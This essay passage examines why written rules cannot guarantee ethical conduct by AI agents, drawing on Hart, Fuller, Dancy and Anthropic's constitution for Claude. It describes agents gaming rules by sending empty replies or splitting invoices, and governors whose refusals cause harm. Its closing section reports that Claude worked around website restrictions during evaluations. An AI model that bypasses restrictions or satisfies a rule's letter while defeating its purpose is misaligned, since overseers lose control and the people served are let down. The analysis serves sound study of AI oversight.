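If all three are true, rules cannot by themselves secure ethical conduct.

### How much the argument proves

Open environments produce many situations that nobody foresaw, but most are harmless. A spending cap of 100 dollars a day works just as well for an invoice in a language the owner has never heard of. Rules can cover unforeseen cases because they depend on only a few facts about each case, and they fail only when they leave out a fact that matters.

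The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart explained in *The Concept of Law* (1961) why written rules are bound to fail sometimes. Rule-makers can't foresee every combination of circumstances, so they haven't decided what they want in each one. A council that bans vehicles from a park to keep it peaceful has probably never thought about a child in an electric toy car. Until that case comes up, the council has no view on how much peace to give up for the child's enjoyment, so a programmer who interviewed every councillor beforehand still wouldn't find the answer.

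Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen argue in *Moral Machines* (2009) that designers can build their own values into a machine's responses when they can foresee the situations it will face. They call this operational morality. A machine that acts more independently in less predictable places also needs some ability to assess moral considerations itself, which they call functional morality. They doubt that top-down principles alone can provide this ability, and they recommend combining principles with learning.

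A running governor must allow or block every action, even when its rules give no verdict. A court in that position can take a week to hear arguments, but a governor has to fall back on a default. If it blocks only listed actions, it lets the unlisted action through, and if it allows only listed actions, it blocks it. Whoever chose that default has decided a case they never considered, and the log may show nothing unusual.

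How often the rules lead to serious mistakes depends on the job. Suppose an agent takes a million actions a year, its rules mishandle one in 10,000, and one in 100 of those mistakes is serious. The agent would make 100 mistakes a year, one of them serious. A company might accept that for hotel bookings but not for prescriptions, and it should compare the figure with how many mistakes people make in the same job.

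The conclusion is also modest, since it is only that rules can't guarantee good conduct. Miles Brundage similarly argues in *Limitations and risks of machine ethics* (2014) that machine ethics may make ethical behaviour more probable in some situations but can't guarantee it, because of the nature of ethics, the limits of computation, and the complexity of the world. Dennis and Fisher, who build machine ethics systems, concede that until philosophers agree on a moral framework, a system that scores the ethical features of a situation can at best choose the right outcome most of the time.

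*Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* points out that norms a neural network has learned only implicitly also tend to fail in new situations. Failure in new situations is therefore not by itself a reason to prefer a model's trained judgement to written rules. The choice depends on how each fails, and rules fail in several ways that need different repairs.

### Vague words

In a 1958 essay, Hart imagined a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a park. It plainly covers cars, but it is unclear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates or toy cars. General words have a core of clear cases and a "penumbra" of doubtful ones, and Hart later called this the open texture of rules.

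A robot that enforces a ban on vehicles in a park needs a definition of "vehicle" that it can apply. If the programmer defines a vehicle as anything with wheels and a motor, the robot will turn away electric wheelchairs and admit a horse-drawn coach. Adding a minimum weight of 200 kilograms lets in the wheelchairs, but also mopeds. Any such definition settles doubtful cases in advance, using features that have little to do with why the council wanted the rule.

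Another legal philosopher, Lon Fuller, replied to Hart in the same year that even the clear cases depend on purpose. Suppose residents want to put a working military truck from the Second World War on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. It is a vehicle by any definition, but it won't run anyone over. If Fuller is right, better definitions can't fully solve the problem, because applying any rule well requires someone who understands what it is for.

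I̶f̶ most cases in a job are clear ones, though, a crude test may be good enough.

A language model used as a judge can consider the rule's purpose, and would probably allow both the wheelchair and the memorial. But model judges can be inconsistent, so an owner should test one several times on the same doubtful cases before relying on it.

### Exceptions without end

A clear rule can still be wrong. Suppose a pharmacy's agent must not refill a prescription before its due date. A patient who is about to travel needs an exception. That exception probably shouldn't apply if the drug is an opioid, unless the patient is dying at home and in pain. Each clause is sensible, but the rule's writers would have added it only after thinking of another patient.

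The philosopher Jonathan Dancy gives a reason to think that a list of exceptions to a moral rule may have no end. He rejects the usual view that a moral consideration always counts in the same direction, even when others outweigh it. In *Moral Reasons* (1993), he imagines borrowing a book from someone and then discovering that the lender had stolen it from a library. Having borrowed a book is normally a reason to return it to the lender, but Dancy argues that here it is no reason at all, rather than a reason outweighed by the library's claim. If a change in circumstances can cancel or even reverse any reason, nobody can list all the changes that would do so. Dancy's position is called particularism, the view that good moral judgement doesn't depend on a supply of general principles.

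Horty replies that reasons can vary in this way and still come from general rules. His default rules already allow stronger considerations to defeat weaker ones, and a further default can cancel another rule entirely. If the lender stole the book, for example, it can cancel the rule about returning the book to the lender. The logic can therefore represent Dancy's case once somebody has thought of it, but the problem for a governor is that the logic can't supply exceptions nobody has thought of.

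Particularism is also a claim about morality as a whole, while a library's agent only has to deal with books. The considerations that matter in a library may be stable enough for a few dozen rules to work well for years. Dancy even allows that some considerations, such as the cruelty of causing pain for fun, might always count the same way. So a particularist could consistently support a firm rule against a grave harm, but could not expect to write all of ethics as such rules.

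### When refusing does the harm

Many governors treat blocking as the safe response. That is sensible for a lift or a train, which can stop and wait for help, but an aircraft in flight can't safely stop, and many ordinary jobs can't be safely paused either.

Imagine an agent that watches a clinic's vaccine refrigerator overnight. The refrigerator loses power, and the agent proposes switching it to a backup circuit. The governor blocks this because the clinic forbids changes to electrical equipment without a technician's approval. By morning the vaccines have spoiled, although the governor applied the rule correctly and the agent broke no rules.

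Let p be the chance that an action causes a harm of size H, and q the chance that doing nothing causes a harm of size K. If only expected harm matters, the governor should block the action only if

p × H > q × K

Suppose the switch has a 1% chance of causing $2,000 in damage, and leaving the refrigerator alone has a 90% chance of ruining $8,000 in vaccines. The expected harm is $20 from acting and $7,200 from blocking the action. A governor that fails closed does not count the expected harm from blocking.

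The governor stopped a rescue that the agent had already chosen, which is closer to holding back a lifeguard than to not attempting a rescue. This weakens any defense of the governor based on the view, held by many philosophers and most legal systems, that causing harm is morally worse than allowing it.

A system can avoid this failure only if it can start an action as well as veto one. Dennis and Fisher describe a later governor by Shim and Arkin that does so. It monitors conversations between people with Parkinson's disease and their caregivers. The disease weakens facial muscles, so a caregiver can miss what a patient is feeling, and their relationship may suffer. The governor intervenes with words or a gesture only when it detects cues such as raised voices. A badly timed remark does little damage, but giving the clinic's governor the power to rewire a building would be much riskier,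 since any mistake in its rules would then cause actions instead of refusals.

### One act, several descriptions

A clinic's AI assistant phones someone to say that Mr Lee has missed his appointment. The governor receives only a phone number and a message, both correctly formatted. The call breaches Lee's confidence if the number belongs to his sister and he had kept his treatment secret from her, but it may also save his life if he lives alone and has a failing heart.

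The breach would be clear to anyone who knew the family, but the software and the moral rule use different descriptions of the act. *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* takes this point from the philosopher Donald Davidson, who observed that one movement can be moving a finger, pulling a trigger and committing murder. People have reasons to respect privacy or prevent harm, but hardly ever have reasons to dial a particular number for its own sake. A governor therefore has to establish which of the morally important descriptions fit the call.

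Engineers can handle the descriptions they expect. The clinic's governor could check who owns each number it calls and whether the patient has agreed to share information with that person. This would catch the call to the sister but miss a call that Lee takes on speakerphone at work, unless somebody had realised that a call to the patient can also inform his colleagues.

The description also affects which rule takes priority. A governor that classifies the call only as a disclosure will block it, and one that classifies it only as an emergency will allow it. Both classifications may be true, so picking whichever is listed first would settle a serious moral conflict by accident. The governor needs to find all the relevant descriptions before it applies its priorities.

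### Keeping the letter

Some rules fail even when everyone agrees that the agent has followed them. Suppose a company requires its customer service agent to answer every complaint within 24 hours. The agent could meet every deadline without helping anyone by sending each customer the message "We have received your complaint" and closing the case. Similarly, an agent could avoid needing approval for a large invoice by splitting it into payments below the approval limit.

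An agent can satisfy a rule without serving its purpose, even if it has no ill will. If a company scores an agent on how many complaints it answers in time, the quickest way to score well is to send empty replies. A rule that accurately described what helpful employees do can stop working once an agent searches for the easiest way to satisfy it.

A precise rule, such as one requiring an agent to answer within 24 hours, is easy to satisfy without serving its purpose. The purpose can be written into the rule, so that the agent must give a "helpful" answer within 24 hours, but "helpful" has many more borderline cases than "24 hours", and deciding them takes judgement. Fixing either problem therefore tends to make the other worse.

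Tax law has long had this problem. Britain's tax code is enormous and detailed, but in 2013 Parliament still added a general anti-abuse rule against arrangements that nobody could reasonably regard as a reasonable course of action. The rule is deliberately vague, and it works because people apply it. Tax officials bring the case, an independent panel gives an opinion, and the taxpayer can go to court. A governor that adopted the same wording would still need people to apply it.

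### How contracts cope with gaps

Businesses face similar problems when they write contracts. Economists call a contract incomplete if it doesn't specify what each side must do in every circumstance, and nearly all contracts are incomplete. The parties fail to foresee some circumstances and leave out others because negotiating the clause would cost more than it is worth. Some clauses would be pointless because no court could find out whether their conditions had been met.

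A clause that isn't worth writing for a single contract can be worth writing for software, because many copies of an agent can use it. Suppose a clause costs 200 dollars to write and test, and protects against a loss of 50,000 dollars that has a one in 1,000 chance of occurring. The expected saving is 50 dollars, so two parties to a single contract would sensibly leave the clause out. A company that runs 1,000 copies of an agent under the same rules would expect to save 50,000 dollars. Developers should therefore write far more detailed rules than an ordinary contract contains, although more detail doesn't help with circumstances that nobody foresees.

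Incomplete contracts between people usually work because people fill the gaps using norms and institutions outside the text. If a contract requires a cleaner to throw away everything left on an office floor, and the cleaner finds a wedding ring there, the cleaner will hand it in. Custom requires this even though the contract doesn't mention it, and a court would probably treat it as an implied term. Alignment researchers have compared AI systems with incomplete contracts since at least 2018, and have proposed research on AI that can fill gaps in its instructions in the same way.

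This seems like the right ability to aim for, but the difficulty then lies in getting the model to understand those norms. It also suits a language-model agent much better than a smart contract, which has no implied terms unless its authors give a person the power to add them.

### What the remedies cost

A designer can make surprises rarer by narrowing the domain. The invoice agent could deal with only twelve suppliers, and a delivery robot could stay inside the warehouse. Within those limits, the designer may be able to foresee nearly everything that matters. This is the most dependable remedy, but it gives up much of what makes a general-purpose agent useful, and people have to do the work that falls outside the limits. A person or a monitoring system also has to detect when the agent has left them. That may be easy when a robot reaches a fence, but it isn't when an unfamiliar company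 has just bought one of the invoice agent's suppliers.

Forbidding actions by default blocks any type of action that the rule writers didn't foresee. This can cause harm by omission, as with the refrigerator. It also doesn't prevent harm from a permitted action in unforeseen circumstances. Any clinic would allow an agent to telephone patients about appointments, but a call could reveal private information if the patient is standing next to his employer.

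The governor can instead refer doubtful cases to a person, who can consider a rule's purpose and recognise an exception that nobody wrote down. If a review costs five dollars in staff time and catches every mistake, and a mistake costs 1,000 dollars, review is worthwhile whenever the chance of a mistake is above 0.5%. But somebody or something has to estimate that chance, and estimates are least reliable for unfamiliar cases. A bad rule may also raise no doubt. The dying patient's early refill, for example, exactly matches the prohibition in the pharmacy's software. Letting the patient or a nurse ask for a review would help, because they know about circumstances that the software can't detect.

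Review also takes time, and at three in the morning the clinic has no one to do it unless it pays someone to be on call. Reviewers may lose their skill too, because someone who sees only the cases that are difficult for a machine gets little practice with ordinary ones. *Motivations and Risks of Machine Ethics*, by Cave, Nyrup and colleagues, discusses the danger that relying on moral machines could weaken people's own moral agency.

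Systems can also learn exceptions from cases. GenEth, which Anderson and Anderson presented in 2014, learns a principle from the judgements of professional ethicists. Dennis and Fisher explain that it scores each possible action on every ethical feature at stake, such as privacy or a patient's safety, and then compares two actions by the differences between their scores. The learned principle divides the possible differences into regions and specifies which action is preferable in each. For example, an action that is much worse for privacy might be preferable if the alternative is slightly worse for safety.

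GenEth can therefore give a verdict on a combination of scores that no ethicist has considered, and explain it by citing the scores and the region. Its developers later connected it to a simulated Nao robot that had to choose between actions such as recharging, reminding a patient to take medication and notifying an overseer. The method still depends on the list of features. If dignity isn't on the list, GenEth can't distinguish two cases that differ only in dignity, even with more examples.

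A neural network trained on a huge number of judgements doesn't need such a list. *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* reports that Delphi, a model trained on 1.7 million crowdsourced moral judgements, predicted people's verdicts with high accuracy but had systematic biases. Learning from cases also requires someone to supply them, and for a grave harm the first real example comes too late.

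That is a good reason to keep a few firm rules against the gravest harms, however the rest of the system works. A firm rule will occasionally give the wrong result, and the people who write it have to accept this in advance. Accepting these errors is reasonable if the harm is enormous, legitimate exceptions are extremely rare, and people have strong incentives to invent false ones. The tradeoff gets worse with every rule added, because ordinary prohibitions have far more legitimate exceptions.

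### Anthropic's mixture of reasons and firm rules

Anthropic's 2026 constitution for Claude is the most prominent attempt to combine these remedies, although it shapes the model through training and is not an external governor. Anthropic considered both clear rules with decision procedures and good values with sound judgement, and it generally chose judgement. Rules can make a model more predictable, transparent and testable, but Anthropic warns that a model may follow them too rigidly or apply them badly in situations nobody anticipated. It wants Claude to apply broad principles in new situations, and thinks Claude must understand the reasons behind those principles to do this.

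Knowing the reason for a rule helps with several of the failures above. A park keeper who knows that the council wants to protect pedestrians can work out what to do about a wheelchair, a memorial or an ambulance, which they couldn't do from the word "vehicle" alone. Anthropic compares its approach to trusting experienced senior professionals to use their judgement instead of following a rigid checklist.

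Anthropic also worries that a model may learn more from a rule than the rule itself. For example, if Claude always had to recommend professional help when a conversation turned to emotional topics, even when this didn't help the person, it might learn that it cares more about protecting itself than about the people it talks to. That lesson could then affect unrelated behaviour. An external governor avoids this problem as long as nobody trains the model on the governor's verdicts.

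The firm rules, which Anthropic calls hard constraints, cover a short list of extreme cases. For instance, Claude must never give significant help to someone attempting a bioweapons attack. Here predictability matters more than getting every unusual case right. A model that weighed each request on its merits would also give attackers a reason to keep trying new arguments. Anthropic tells Claude to follow these constraints even when an argument for breaking one seems compelling.

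The hard constraints only prohibit actions by Claude itself. For example, Claude must not assist in an attack, but it has no absolute duty to prevent one. Claude can always satisfy all the constraints at once by refusing, so they can never conflict, but this design accepts harm by omission. Anthropic acknowledges that refusal can be wrong for other reasons and leaves those cases to judgement.

Even these rules have unclear cases, since somebody has to decide how much help is "significant". The part of the constitution that relies on judgement is harder to check from outside. In *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, Shany, a law professor, notes that many parts offer broad principles instead of clear-cut rules, but that the document also defines its terms, ranks its priorities and gives many examples. An auditor could use these to argue that Claude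 had made a bad decision, but not to prove it the way one can prove that a payment exceeded 100 dollars.

### Working around a restriction

In October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* disclosed that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites. In most of these cases, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal. Because the cases are examples, they don't show how often Claude meets a restriction and stops as it should.

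The evidence shows that training a model on well-explained values doesn't reliably keep it within limits, which is a good reason to have a check outside the model. It also shows that an external restriction may not be enough if some actions can bypass it. It doesn't establish how well a governor would work if every action had to pass through it.

Such a governor might still have missed some of these actions. Opening a page or submitting a form is usually harmless, and the governor would have had to detect when such a step evaded a limit. A governor that allowed only listed websites and types of form would have blocked more of these actions, but also much of the browsing that makes a web agent useful.

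Anthropic responded with two of the remedies. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved* (2026) reports that the company is changing Claude's training to make such behaviour less likely. Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026) reports that it also narrowed the domain by cutting off live web access for its internal evaluations. The cutoff protects other people's websites during testing, but the evaluations now reveal less about how Claude will behave when customers use it on the live web.
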